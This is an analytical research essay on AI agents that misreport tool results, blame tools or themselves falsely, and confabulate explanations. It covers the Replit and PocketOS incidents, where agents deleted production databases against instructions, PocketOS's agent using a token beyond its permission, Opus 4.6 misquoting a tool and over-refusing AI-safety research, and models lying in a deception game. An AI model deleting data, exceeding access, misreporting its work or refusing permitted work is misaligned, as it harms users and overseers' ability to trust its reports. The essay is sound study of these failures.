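A model in one of these tasks might have told the user that the price tool was broken. It would have been wrong, because the tool returned the value Soni had specified. But Soni had chosen that value to look implausible, so the suspicion would have been reasonable. ToolFailBench records whether the answer used the result and has no label for what the model said about the tool. The models also couldn't repeat a call before answering, so a model that suspected a fault had no way to check.

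Soni also had to separate the models' errors from faults in the test setup. Soni excluded one model because a formatting mismatch garbled its output. Two others, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, never made a valid tool call but sometimes worded their answers as though quoting a tool. The program that reads the calls may have contributed to mistral-7b's failures, so if the model had blamed that program, it might have been right.

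### The missing control

Sethi and colleagues describe an "unfaithful refusal", in which the agent hides a real fault and invents a false one. The agent does not give the requested value and offers a false reason, such as not being allowed to see account balances, when the tool does provide balances but has failed. These refusals were rare, making up at most 1.74% of responses to requests within the tool's scope.

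False refusals are also easy to overcount. Some requests were for information the tool didn't offer, so refusals that gave this reason were accurate. The automated judge marked some of these refusals as false, but a human annotator who checked ten of them confirmed none as false. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) also looked for false refusals, by feeding silent failures from 12 tools to four models. According to Sethi and colleagues, it found more of them when the instructions included safety language.

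Hiding a real fault and inventing a false one both misinform the user about the tool, and could come from the same habit. An agent that writes whatever usually comes next will report a result when it can produce a plausible one, and give a common excuse when it can't. Either report makes the agent look more competent than the truth would, so training could reward both.

An agent that reliably reports real tool faults may still blame its tools for its own errors. Let h be the probability that an agent reports a tool fault when the tool has failed, and let f, the rate of false blame, be the probability that it reports one when the tool worked and the agent made the error. Guo and colleagues' test with the broken file reader concerns h, and neither it nor ToolFailBench measures f. An agent that blamed its tools for every failure would have h = 1 and f = 1, so it would get a perfect score on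 that test while falsely blaming a tool for every mistake of its own.

A reported fault is evidence of a real one only if the rate at which agents report real faults (h) is higher than the rate at which they blame tools for their own errors (f). In the broken-reader test, h averaged at most 37.5%. If the same agents also blamed their tools for 37.5% of their own errors, their reports would give the user no evidence that a tool had failed.

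The missing control is the same task with a working tool and an agent that makes an error. For the March invoice, the service would be down and the date right in one run, and the service would be up and the date wrong in the other. If both calls return only "request failed", the agent can't tell the two runs apart, and blaming the service in both is a guess. The researchers should then repeat the pair with full error messages. If the agent reads that the date was wrong and still blames the service, a lack of information doesn't explain the false blame. A third run, with both faults, would show whether the agent mentions its own error.

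Getting the agent to make the error is harder than breaking a tool. Researchers could alter a correct call, but then the agent would be right to deny the mistake. A better method would be to find tasks on which agents often make the error on their own, and run the same tasks with the tool disabled for comparison.

They would also need to record what the agent had read before it named a cause. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,191 runs with planted faults and found that the same fault could leave agents with very different evidence, because each agent chose what to look up. The overall rate at which agents accepted bad data could look meaningful even when few or no agents had seen evidence against it in time. A rate of false blame would have the same weakness if it mixed agents that had read the error message with agents that had not. Even among agents that had read it,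 behaviour alone may not show which cause the agent represented internally. Internal evidence like that gathered in Anthropic's study of misreported tool results could help.

### Classification

Claude most likely confabulated the attack and the numbers in the Huber session. It made a claim, withdrew it and repeated it within 14 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with either a stable belief or a plan. The inventions only loosely fit the definition of a confabulated excuse, because Claude had correctly blamed itself for the premature merge and did not clearly use them to explain a failure. The raw tool output and Claude's reasoning just before 2:51 are missing. Resampling from that point would show whether Claude returned to the same attack or invented a different story each time.

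The cancelled-call reports describe agents hiding real faults, so these cases fall outside all three kinds of false blame. The agents were plausibly filling a gap, but nobody has published the logs and replays needed to test that explanation.

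## Replit and PocketOS: explanations after a deleted database

When Huber asked Claude whether the attack on his project was real, Claude admitted that it had made the attack up. An agent writes admissions the same way it writes excuses, from its context and what it has learned to expect. It can therefore also produce false self-blame, where it blames its own action or motive for a failure that had a different cause. False self-blame is easy to believe because an agent seems to gain nothing by inventing faults of its own.

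Suppose the date in the March invoice example was right and the billing service really was down. The user angrily asks why the agent ruined the report, and the agent replies that it carelessly sent the wrong date. The operator would then rewrite the agent's instructions while the service stayed broken.

In two well-known incidents, an agent deleted a company's production data (the live data the business runs on) and then had to explain itself to the owner. In both cases there is good evidence that the agent deleted the data, but much less evidence for its explanations.

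### An empty database at Replit

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app for his business community, SaaStr, with the coding agent of the software company Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's database. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies, and Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the agent had deleted production data, which he called unacceptable.

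SaaStr also claims that the agent "attempted to conceal the action", but doesn't quote a denial. The closest thing to one is a remark reported by 80 Level, in which the agent told Lemkin that the system had worked when he last logged in but the database now appeared empty, so something must have cleared it in between. If the agent had cleared the database itself and still had the command in its context, the remark was a palter, a true statement that would naturally have led Lemkin to look for an outside cause.

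The agent later admitted running a database command without permission. It said it had "panicked" when it saw that the database "appeared empty", and had thought the command was safe because Drizzle, a database tool, had reported no changes.

This confession has the events in a strange order. If the database was already empty when the agent ran the command, that command did not empty it. The agent might have deleted the data with an earlier command, or its first query might have looked in the wrong place and found nothing. The message from Drizzle also suggests that this command was not the cause, since a command with no changes to make should not have deleted anything. The agent may therefore have confessed to the wrong command, though Masad's post leaves little doubt that the agent deleted the data.

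The agent's claim that it panicked is even less well supported. A log could show an agent running commands in quick succession without checking the results, but not whether it panicked. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent repeated the explanation under questioning, saying it had "panicked instead of thinking". When asked to score its failure, it gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of catastrophe. No such scale exists, so the score fits Coltheart and Turner's description of confabulation as answering an unanswerable question.

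### The rollback that was supposed to be impossible

The agent made another false claim that could have done more harm. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had assured him Replit's rollback feature could not restore a database, and that the agent had destroyed every version anyway. He tried the rollback, and it worked. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, and an article quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits it to Replit, but the data was recovered in all three accounts.

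Lemkin called the claim a lie, while Fortune left open whether the agent had made it up or didn't know about the recovery options. Ignorance seems more likely. SaaStr, which had little reason to excuse the agent, says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback. According to Replit's public quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, a rollback reverts database changes. But with many other tools, restoring an earlier version of the code leaves the database unchanged, so an agent relying on general knowledge could easily have got this wrong.

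Telling Lemkin that the damage was permanent would also have been a poor lie. If the agent wanted to hide or minimize the damage, it should have favored a rollback.

A lack of documentation explains only the claim about the feature. The agent also claimed to have destroyed every version, which was a claim about its own actions, and the successful rollback showed that it was false. This was false self-blame, and Lemkin could have lost his data by believing it. The experienced users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues rated misreports about an agent's tools as mild, but a user who wrongly believes that recovery is impossible may not attempt it.

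After the incident, Replit gave the agent access to its documentation and separated test databases from live ones.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion happened on April 24, 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6.

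Crane says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing, when it found that some login details did not match. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent used the token to send a single request, which in nine seconds deleted a storage volume holding the production data and its backups.

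Railway confirms the central facts in its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to send a valid deletion request, which Railway's API carried out immediately. Railway's dashboard delayed such deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them. The company has since added the same delay to the API.

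Crane accused Cursor of advertising protections that had failed, and argued that written instructions to a model cannot be the only safeguard. He criticized Railway for deleting volumes without confirmation, storing backups in the same volume as the data, and issuing tokens with far too much power. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

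Railway accepts some of this. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens were available, but that the process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious. He also says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway eventually recovered the data.

Crane had restored his system from a three-month-old copy because he believed that nothing newer was recoverable. He had read in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Crane was sincere, yet he made much the same mistake after reading the documentation as the Replit agent made without it. This is another reason not to assume that the Replit agent was lying.

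### The written confession

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and listed other failings. Crane presents the reply as an admission on the record, but The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, warned readers to be sceptical of details the chatbot reported about itself. The table separates the parts of the confession that can be checked against outside evidence from those that depend on the agent's word.

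| Claim in the confession | What could check it | Evidence in Crane's and Railway's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the volume without being asked | The log and the user's instructions | Both accounts support it |
| It did not read Railway's documentation first | The log of pages and files it opened | Crane gives only the delete command |
| It did not check whether environments shared the volume | The log of its earlier calls | Crane gives only the delete command |
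| It wanted to "fix" the mismatched login details | Its reasoning before the call | Both accounts say so, but perhaps because the agent did |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Its reasoning before the call | None |
| It violated every principle it was given | The full list of its instructions | Crane agrees; the confession quotes a ban on guessing, which applies, and a rule about git, which doesn't clearly apply |

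The git rule forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user requests them. The agent deleted the volume through a request to a cloud provider, which is not a git command. It argued that deleting a volume was far worse than the examples in the rule. That is reasonable, but it means the deletion broke the rule's spirit, not its wording.

As Crane quotes it, the confession also omits one of the most troubling steps, the agent's taking a token from an unrelated file. It does not mention the missing confirmation step or the fact that deletion was immediate, though Railway later changed the immediate deletion. An agent reviewing its actions in order would have reached the token before the deletion. This agent seems instead to have compared the outcome with its rules and reported the mismatches.

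The agent may have guessed, as it said. "Guessed" is a fair description of any agent that deletes a volume without checking what it contains. But another model could have written the same sentence from the same transcript, much as outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments named the same causes as the participants. Unless the agent drew on something other than the transcript, an investigator learns little from its explanation that isn't already in the log.

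### Questions that supply the answer

In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke argues that Lemkin probably kept pressing the Replit agent about its mistakes until it admitted that it had made everything up. Lemkin also asked it to write a grovelling apology to Replit's support team. Goedecke thinks such treatment makes further mistakes more likely, because a model's earlier messages influence its later ones and a model that has described itself as incompetent may continue in that role. He offers no experiment to support this. He infers Lemkin's approach from Lemkin's posts, though 80 Level also describes Lemkin drilling the agent until it admitted all its mistakes.

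The wording of a question can affect an agent's answer even when the user isn't angry. "Why did you destroy my data?" assumes that the agent destroyed the data and that it had a reason. When users asked OpenAI's o3 about a program that had never run, it made up the output, and an agent asked for a motive can make one up in the same way. Anger adds another cue because, in the human writing that models learn from, people usually respond to an angry accusation by defending themselves or apologising.

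In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) from Google DeepMind provide experimental evidence that agents can mistake a user's error for their own. They added a confident but wrong suggestion from the user to tasks in six existing benchmarks. Performance fell in almost every combination of model and benchmark. The largest relative drop was 46.7%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on command-line tasks, where its success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

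The researchers then examined how agents described the planted suggestions during software repairs. An automated judge first collected statements that the agent explicitly framed as its own idea or the user's, then checked in a second pass whether each one concerned the planted suggestion. In both models they examined, agents presented the suggestion as their own more than twice as often as in runs where nobody had planted it. In one run, the user had blamed the problem on a login form not cleaning its input, and the agent later wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem".

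The comparison runs were necessary because an agent can reach the same wrong idea without help, and because the judge makes errors. On a more charitable reading of the results, an agent that adopts a suggestion does hold the idea and is wrong only about where it came from. Nobody in these runs accused the agent of anything, so the study measures mistaken claims of authorship rather than false confessions. Such a claim can lead to a false confession, though, because if the repair failed and the user asked what went wrong, the agent's context would already contain its own statement that the bad idea was its own.

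Their other results show that when agents went along with a wrong suggestion, they usually accepted it as fact without examining it. They did this in 53.5% to 89.3% of such cases, depending on the model, and appealed to the user's authority in less than 10%. An agent might accept the premise of an accusation in the same way, without any special deference to the accuser.

Agents also sometimes didn't voice their disagreement. In simulated customer-service conversations, three Gemini models recognized a problem with the request in their reasoning in about 92% of runs on average. They failed to tell an ordinary user about it in 23.0% to 33.8% of those runs, and a user who kept insisting on the bad idea in a lower 14.5% to 26.2%. Pressure therefore doesn't always make an agent give in, at least when the user demands an explanation rather than an apology.

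### Words placed in a model's mouth

A confession would be stronger evidence if models had some access to what they had meant to do. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic by writing part of a model's reply for it. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

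Lindsey then changed the model's internal activity. He recorded the activity when someone asked the model about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. This gave him a feature for "bread", which is a direction in the model's internal activity linked to that concept. He added the feature to the activity at the original sentence, before the word he had filled in. Claude Opus 4.1 now claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and invented a reason why the word had come to mind. It soon recognized that the reason was bizarre and backed away from it. In another example, where the reason was more plausible, it remained confident.

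Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words, using another Claude model to judge whether each answer disowned the word. Adding the matching feature made Opus 4.1 disown the word less often. For comparison, Lindsey added a feature for an unrelated word, to check that the effect depended on the concept and not just on the disturbance. Adding the matching feature only after the filled-in word did not have a similar effect. The model therefore seemed to be using a trace of what it had been about to say, rather than just rereading the conversation and judging whether the word fitted.

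The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, weaker in the other models that showed it, and depended on adding the feature slightly more than halfway through the network. Lindsey's most-cited success rate comes from a separate test, which measured detection of inserted thoughts rather than recognition of filled-in words. He told models he might insert a thought and asked them to report it. Opus 4.1 detected and named the thought in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and the standard Claude models reported no thoughts in 100 trials where nothing had been inserted. Lindsey describes the abilities he found as highly unreliable in general.

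He tried only a few prompts, and inserted features don't occur in normal use. The features may also have meanings other than the intended one. He also suggests that a simple mechanism could explain the result, such as a circuit that compares a reply with what the model had been about to predict. Checking one word this way is very different from recalling why one deleted a database. Compaction should make recall harder still, because the model would no longer have access to the activity that accompanied the original exchange.

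The experiment shows that a model's answer can depend on a trace of its earlier intentions, so a confession could be honest. But in the same experiment, a model also claimed a word Lindsey had written and gave a reason for choosing it. Lindsey had to alter the model's internal activity to get this result, whereas an angry user changes only the text. The study by Wu and colleagues is closer to what happened at Replit, because planting suggestions in the text was enough to make agents claim more of the user's ideas as their own.

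### Classification

The published evidence is not enough to classify the Replit agent's remark that something had cleared the database. The remark was misleading if the agent knew about its own command, but could have been sincere if the database looked empty beforehand. The agent's claim that rollback could not restore databases was most likely an honest mistake caused by missing documentation. It isn't false blame in the strict sense, because nobody had tried the rollback yet, so it had not failed. The agent's claims that it panicked and that it destroyed every version look confabulated.

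In the reply Crane quotes, the PocketOS agent correctly admitted deleting the volume and did not falsely blame a tool. It may have overstated how many rules it had broken. Its account of its motives might be true, but the evidence doesn't show that the agent was remembering what it had intended.

Neither case has a full, timestamped log that includes the agent's reasoning before the deletion. On Replit, a rollback also reverts the agent's conversation, so an investigator would need to save a copy of the conversation before rolling back. Resampling each agent's reply to angry and neutral versions of the owner's question, starting from the point just before it was asked, would show how much of each confession came from the owner's wording.

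Researchers should also accuse agents of deletions that another program made. If an agent confessed to 90% of the deletions it made and 60% of those it didn't, a confession would raise the odds that it was responsible by a factor of only 1.5.

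## Claude Opus 4.6: looking inside the model for a cover story

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and Crane could judge its motives only from what it wrote. Anthropic, which makes the model, can also examine the calculations the model performs before it writes anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, its report on pre-release tests, describes two cases in which researchers suspected deception and looked inside the model to check. In one, the model had misquoted a tool, and in the other it had given an odd reason for refusing a request.

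Both cases show how an investigator might look for the motive that distinguishes a strategic misreport, although neither is an example of false blame. That motive is hard to establish from logs and replays alone. Anthropic describes its use of these methods as experimental, and each method can go wrong in its own ways.

### Features and their labels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As it processes each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Anthropic's introduction for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), compares activations to neural activity in the human brain. A single number in an activation is usually hard to interpret because it contributes to many concepts at once.

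Researchers therefore train a small additional network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite an activation x as a sum of simpler parts:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of that direction in this activation. The network may have tens of thousands of directions, but training pushes it to use only a few at a time, so nearly all the f values are zero for any one token. Each direction is a feature, which is active on a token when its f is above zero.

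The directions the network finds have no labels, so researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts on which it is most active and the words it makes the model more likely to write. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic then used pairs of texts that contrasted in a chosen concept, such as deception, to look for features linked to it.

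A feature's label can be wrong or too narrow. Even a well-labeled "deception" feature may be active because the model is reading about deception. In its system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports removing groups of transcripts in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. An autoencoder can also miss a concept, because its reconstruction is inexact and it covers only one layer.

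An active feature may also have no effect on what the model writes next. To address this, Anthropic used attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly features influenced one another and the model's next token. These graphs are approximate, but they can help distinguish features that produced a word from those that were merely active nearby.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Anthropic made one by training an early version of Opus 4.6 to write 256 tokens of text about the meaning of an activation from a single token. In one example, the model was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The oracle received the activation from the line break after it and wrote that the next line would probably be about a rabbit. The oracle had apparently detected a prediction that the model had not yet written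 out.

In the same explanation, the oracle suggested that the text was informal internet content from around 2015 to 2020. Nothing in the line indicates those years. The oracle is itself a language model and can fill gaps with plausible details, so an investigator who uses it to detect confabulation may get explanations that are also confabulated. Anthropic gives a similar warning in the Mythos Preview card, where it renames the method "activation verbalizer". Anthropic treats an explanation as solid evidence only for concepts that recur consistently, especially across several tokens.

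*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to train such a system. One model turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The text therefore has to carry information about the activation, but training doesn't check individual sentences, so a description with a false detail could still produce a good reconstruction.

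### The tool that returned 492

In automated tests, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported a tool's result when the result was wrong or surprising, usually by claiming that the tool had returned the expected one. In the example Anthropic analysed, the correct answer to a maths problem was 491 and the tool returned 492, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

An initial analysis found active features related to bugs and deception, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had misquoted the tool on purpose. The table lists the signals in the order they appeared in the text.

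| Point in the session | Internal signal | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the problem, before calling the tool | A feature for numbers ending in 91 | The model has already worked out the answer |
| The model reads the tool's result | A feature for numbers ending in 92 | The model has registered what the tool returned |
| The model writes its report | The earlier calculation outweighs the tool's result | The number 491 comes from the model's own work |
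| The model has just written "491" | Features for deception and mistakes; the oracle describes a deceptive response | The model may have recognized that its report is misleading |

The attribution graph showed two mechanisms competing to supply the number. One pushed the output towards 492, the tool's result, and the other towards 491, the answer the model had worked out earlier. Anthropic concluded that the model had inserted its own answer because the second mechanism was stronger, not because the model intended to deceive anyone.

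Knowing where 491 came from doesn't settle why the model attributed it to the tool, because a person who lied about a calculator's output would also take the false number from their own calculation. The better evidence for a slip is that the tool's result pushed the model towards writing 492. If the model had been trying to hide that number, we might expect the result to push it away from 492.

Soni suspected a similar competition in ToolFailBench between remembered values and a tool's results, although Anthropic's model had calculated its value. Anthropic traced the source in only one episode, and other episodes may have other causes.

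### When the model noticed

A language model writes one token at a time, and its activity on a later token can't affect a token it has already written. The deception features that Anthropic found on the tokens after "491" therefore could not have caused the model to write "491". They are consistent with the model making a mistake and then noticing it.

Anthropic offers two further signs that the model noticed. On the token after "491", the oracle described the assistant as "about to complete a deceptive response". It also described the assistant as giving "a subtly wrong answer", although 491 was the right answer to the problem and wrong only as a report of what the tool returned. The evidence for deception in general is therefore stronger than the evidence for the oracle's account of what the deception was.

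Anthropic also had the model write the user's next message, to see what it expected the user to say. The replies included "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?", and Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model recognized its report as false. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to how often the model writes such questions after an accurate report, because users often ask "are you sure?" about correct numbers too.

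If the model did notice, its next statement matters more than its first. If the user asks whether the tool returned 491, a model that checks the result and answers 492 has corrected a slip. A model that still internally represents its report as false and repeats it is lying by Carson's definition, even though the original report was innocent. If nobody asks, the model can leave the user misinformed by saying nothing more. Anthropic points out in a separate post on lie detectors that a detector scores only assertions, so it could miss this silence.

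Anthropic adds that training on such episodes could in theory make a model more deceptive elsewhere, though it has no evidence that this happened. The concern comes from research on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one bad behaviour led it to behave badly more broadly. If a model regards its own report on a maths problem as deceptive and training rewards that report, the model may learn to deceive in other situations too.

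### Misquoting a tool is not blaming it

Opus 4.6 made a faulty tool look correct. This is the reverse of false blame, and it is closer to the hidden tool failures that Guo and colleagues measured. If the model had honestly reported that the tool returned 492 but that it believed the answer was 491, it would have blamed the tool correctly.

The same mechanism could still produce false blame. Suppose the tool correctly returns 491, but the model has already miscalculated the answer as 492. If the model's own answer again overrides the tool's output, the model will report that the tool returned 492. When the user finds the error, the tool will appear to have caused it, and the model may blame the tool. Neither statement would require a motive to avoid blame. Anthropic's example doesn't test this case, because there the model was right and the tool was wrong.

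Anthropic doesn't seem to have made the mechanism a regular subject of its system cards, though later research could have shown how common it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists three topics under its analyses of model internals: the monitoring of internal activity, the model's awareness of being evaluated, and its awareness of being graded. No heading mentions misreported tool results, though the monitoring section might include an example. Anthropic does report that Opus 4.8 is much less likely than earlier models to leave flawed code unreported. But users have complained that the same model invented the results of cancelled tool calls, so an analysis like the one for 492 would be valuable.

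### An odd reason for a refusal

Elsewhere in the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic looked directly for a false excuse. The UK AI Security Institute had told the company that earlier Claude models refused some requests to help with its research. Anthropic reproduced the problem with reasonable requests for help with AI safety research. Its Claude 4.5 models refused around 60% of them, and Opus 4.6 refused 14%.

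Opus 4.6 refused one user's request for a program that would rewrite test prompts so that a model could not tell it was being tested. Such a program makes safety tests more realistic, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Opus 4.6 objected that the task involved deception, which Anthropic considered a plausible concern. It also objected that the program would undermine safety evaluations, which made little sense, since the user wanted to improve them. Anthropic wondered whether this second objection was a "false cover story" for some other motive.

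Features for harmful, illegal and deceptive behaviour became active while the model was still reading the request, starting around the line that said the tested model should not be able to tell. Anthropic therefore interpreted them as the model's view of the request, not its own intentions. When the model gave its strange objection, Anthropic found no features for concealment, deception or false excuses beyond those already active on the prompt.

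The request was about deceiving a model, so any reader who understood it would have had deception in mind. An investigator who saw only that deception features were active during the refusal might have mistaken this for evidence that the model was lying about its reasons.

The oracle described a harmful request that called for refusal, which supported Anthropic's reading. But one of its descriptions mentioned "creating malware/backdoor code", which the user had not asked for. The oracle may have been describing the model's mistaken view of the request, or it may have added the mention of malware itself.

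Anthropic compares two explanations, a cover story and a sincere objection, but the model may instead have confabulated its reason. Anthropic found that these refusals seemed to be a reaction to wording that is common in attempts at misuse, such as a user justifying a request before anyone has questioned it. If the wording triggered the refusal, the model may then have come up with an objection to explain it, without concealing anything. Slightly different prompts often avoided the refusals, which gives this explanation some support, because a model that sincerely objected to a program's purpose should object however the user words the request. But the wording may also have changed how the model understood the purpose.

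An investigator could test this by keeping the purpose fixed and changing only the suspicious wording. If Opus 4.6 then agreed to help, its stated objection probably didn't cause the refusal. A search for concealment features can't replace this test, because a confabulating model has no known reason to conceal anything.

### What the absence of a signal is worth

The lack of new concealment signals is evidence against a cover story, but its strength depends on how often the features detect real cover stories. Let s be the probability that the features become active during a cover story, and r the probability that they become active during a sincere explanation. If they stay inactive, the odds that the model is giving a cover story are multiplied by (1 − s)/(1 − r).

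If r is 0.1 and the features detect 90% of cover stories, their absence divides the odds of a cover story by nine. If they detect only 30%, the odds fall by less than a quarter. Anthropic gives no value for s in its account of the refusal, so we can't turn its result into a probability.

The example was also difficult for the method because the subject of the request had already activated some deception features, and a cover story might have used those same features. The investigators could then have seen nothing new even if the model had been lying. A refusal of a request that had nothing to do with deception would have been easier to interpret.

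Such features do sometimes activate, however, and can reveal what the chain of thought leaves out. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reports that internal readings from early versions of that model sometimes indicated concealment that its written reasoning did not mention. A few successes don't show how many cases these methods miss.

### A stuck model that was right about its environment

Opus 4.6 also sometimes concluded that a task was impossible or that its environment was broken. Anthropic came across these episodes while monitoring features linked to awareness of being tested. One class of these features was active for relevant reasons in about 1 in 1,000 training transcripts. In some of those transcripts, the model was stuck on a problem and had begun to suspect that it was being tested.

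Anthropic quotes two examples. In one, the task required a database, but the model found it "essentially empty" and wondered whether this was a test. Anthropic confirms that nobody had set the database up. In the other, the task was to prove a theorem, but the model found that the statement failed for n = 0 and n = 1. It considered that the real test might be whether it noticed. Anthropic says only that the model believed the theorem was false, but one counterexample refutes a general statement, so the model had good reason for that belief if its arithmetic was right.

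Opus 4.6's blame was justified in these examples because it had found an obstacle that it had not created, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed its environment after missing a button. Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested was a separate guess. An empty database is a real fault whether it is part of a test or somebody forgot to set it up.

Two quotations don't show that Opus 4.6 is usually right when it suspects its environment. Anthropic selected the transcripts using features for being tested rather than features for broken tools, and it doesn't report how often the model suspected its environment of a fault the model had caused. For a fair comparison, researchers could give the model an empty database and a working one that it tends to query incorrectly, then check whether its internal activity differs when it blames each.

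### Lies that labelled features missed

*The Secret Agenda* gives the strongest reason to doubt that a model is being honest when a deception feature is inactive. The researchers adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing side. They gave each model an invented record of the game up to the sixth round, assigned it the role of secret leader, and had the other players demand to know which side it was on. The model would probably lose if it told the truth but might win if it lied. All 38 models lied at least once.

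The researchers then examined features in one of Google's Gemma models, using labels generated by another model. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers raised or lowered more than 100 deception-related features, and none of these changes stopped the model from lying about its role. Changing a feature for bananas in the same way did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

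*The Secret Agenda* also reports a more encouraging result from 149 prompts about insider trading. When the researchers ignored the labels and compared overall patterns of activity, responses that carried out a trade separated clearly from refusals. This doesn't show that unlabelled activity can identify a lie, because carrying out a trade isn't the same as lying about one. The method may simply have recognized trade orders, since the features that differed most included "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns".

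Anthropic's features may be more reliable, since it chose them with contrasting texts and checked how they behaved in individual transcripts. The secrecy feature suggests that the Gemma model represented something relevant under a different label. The game results are also preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models. Still, the features that were inactive in the game also missed some examples of insider trading from earlier research, so the game's artificiality can't be the whole explanation.

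*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. In the study, a Llama model and a Gemma model judged whether statements were true, under instructions to answer truthfully, neutrally or deceptively. Some features responded strongly to the deceptive instructions, and the models' internal activity formed distinct truthful and deceptive regions. However, these features may have been responding to the instruction to deceive, so they might not be active when an agent blames a tool without being told to.

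The failure to stop the lies by adjusting features is also hard to interpret, because a feature can affect behaviour in more than one way. The Mythos Preview card describes an experiment with a feature for unsafe and risky code. Weakening the feature made a forbidden search for login details less likely, but so did strengthening it, apparently because the model then treated the search as dangerous and refused. Turning a feature up or down may therefore not show what it represents.

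### Deception signals during guesses

Another objection is that deception features may be active when a model is only guessing. The blog post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that a model invents answers for the same reason a student guesses in an exam. According to the post, researchers see deception-related features activate while a model is hallucinating.

The post doesn't name the research. The closest match appears to be *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?*, a study on the AI Alignment Forum. Its detector read a model's activations and responded when the model lied on request and when it made up answers to unanswerable questions. But it also responded when the model wrote fiction and when it correctly answered reasoning or coding questions. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than the post makes, which is that one lie detector responded to guesses.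 Because the detector also responded to correct answers, its response can't show that a guessing model knew it was being deceptive.

If deception features behave like this detector, they can't distinguish a strategic misreport from a confabulated excuse. An agent that has lost an error message and guesses "outage" might represent its answer as made up, which could activate the same feature as a deliberate lie. Even the blog post doesn't call such guesses lies, because the model has no better answer to hide.

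One reply is to look for a second signal that shows whether the model knows the truth. *Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes a deceptive model, which has the relevant knowledge but doesn't express it, from a hallucinating model, which lacks that knowledge. The paper concedes that researchers often can't verify directly whether a model knows a fact.

Features may help with this. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for a feature that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, repeating an earlier finding on a larger model. The best feature scored 0.814, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler classifier trained directly on the activations scored 0.887, but the difference was not statistically significant. An investigator may therefore be able to detect that a model lacks knowledge without using a sparse autoencoder.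 But recognizing a name is much simpler than knowing why a tool call failed, and *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that similar detectors often depend on accidental patterns in their test data.

An agent's log makes part of this question easier to answer. An investigator can check whether the error message was in the context when the agent blamed the tool, whereas nobody can easily list everything a model learned in training. But the 492 example shows why two signals are not enough. The model had registered the tool's real result but reported a different one, and deception features were active. An investigator who ignored the order of these events would have called the report a lie. Anthropic concluded otherwise because it also traced what had produced the number and saw that the deception features became active afterwards.

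### Classification

The evidence suggests that Opus 4.6 misquoted the tool result unintentionally in the 492 report and may then have recognized that the report was misleading. The report does not count as false blame. Anthropic traced this explanation in only one episode, so it may not hold for every tool result that the model misquoted. We have no comparison with accurate reports, and we don't know what the model would have said if a user had asked it to confirm the number.

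Anthropic's evidence does not establish that the refusal contained a cover story. The model could have sincerely misunderstood the request or confabulated its second objection, and rewording the request would help show which. In the database example, the model correctly identified a fault in its environment, and it probably did so in the theorem example too.

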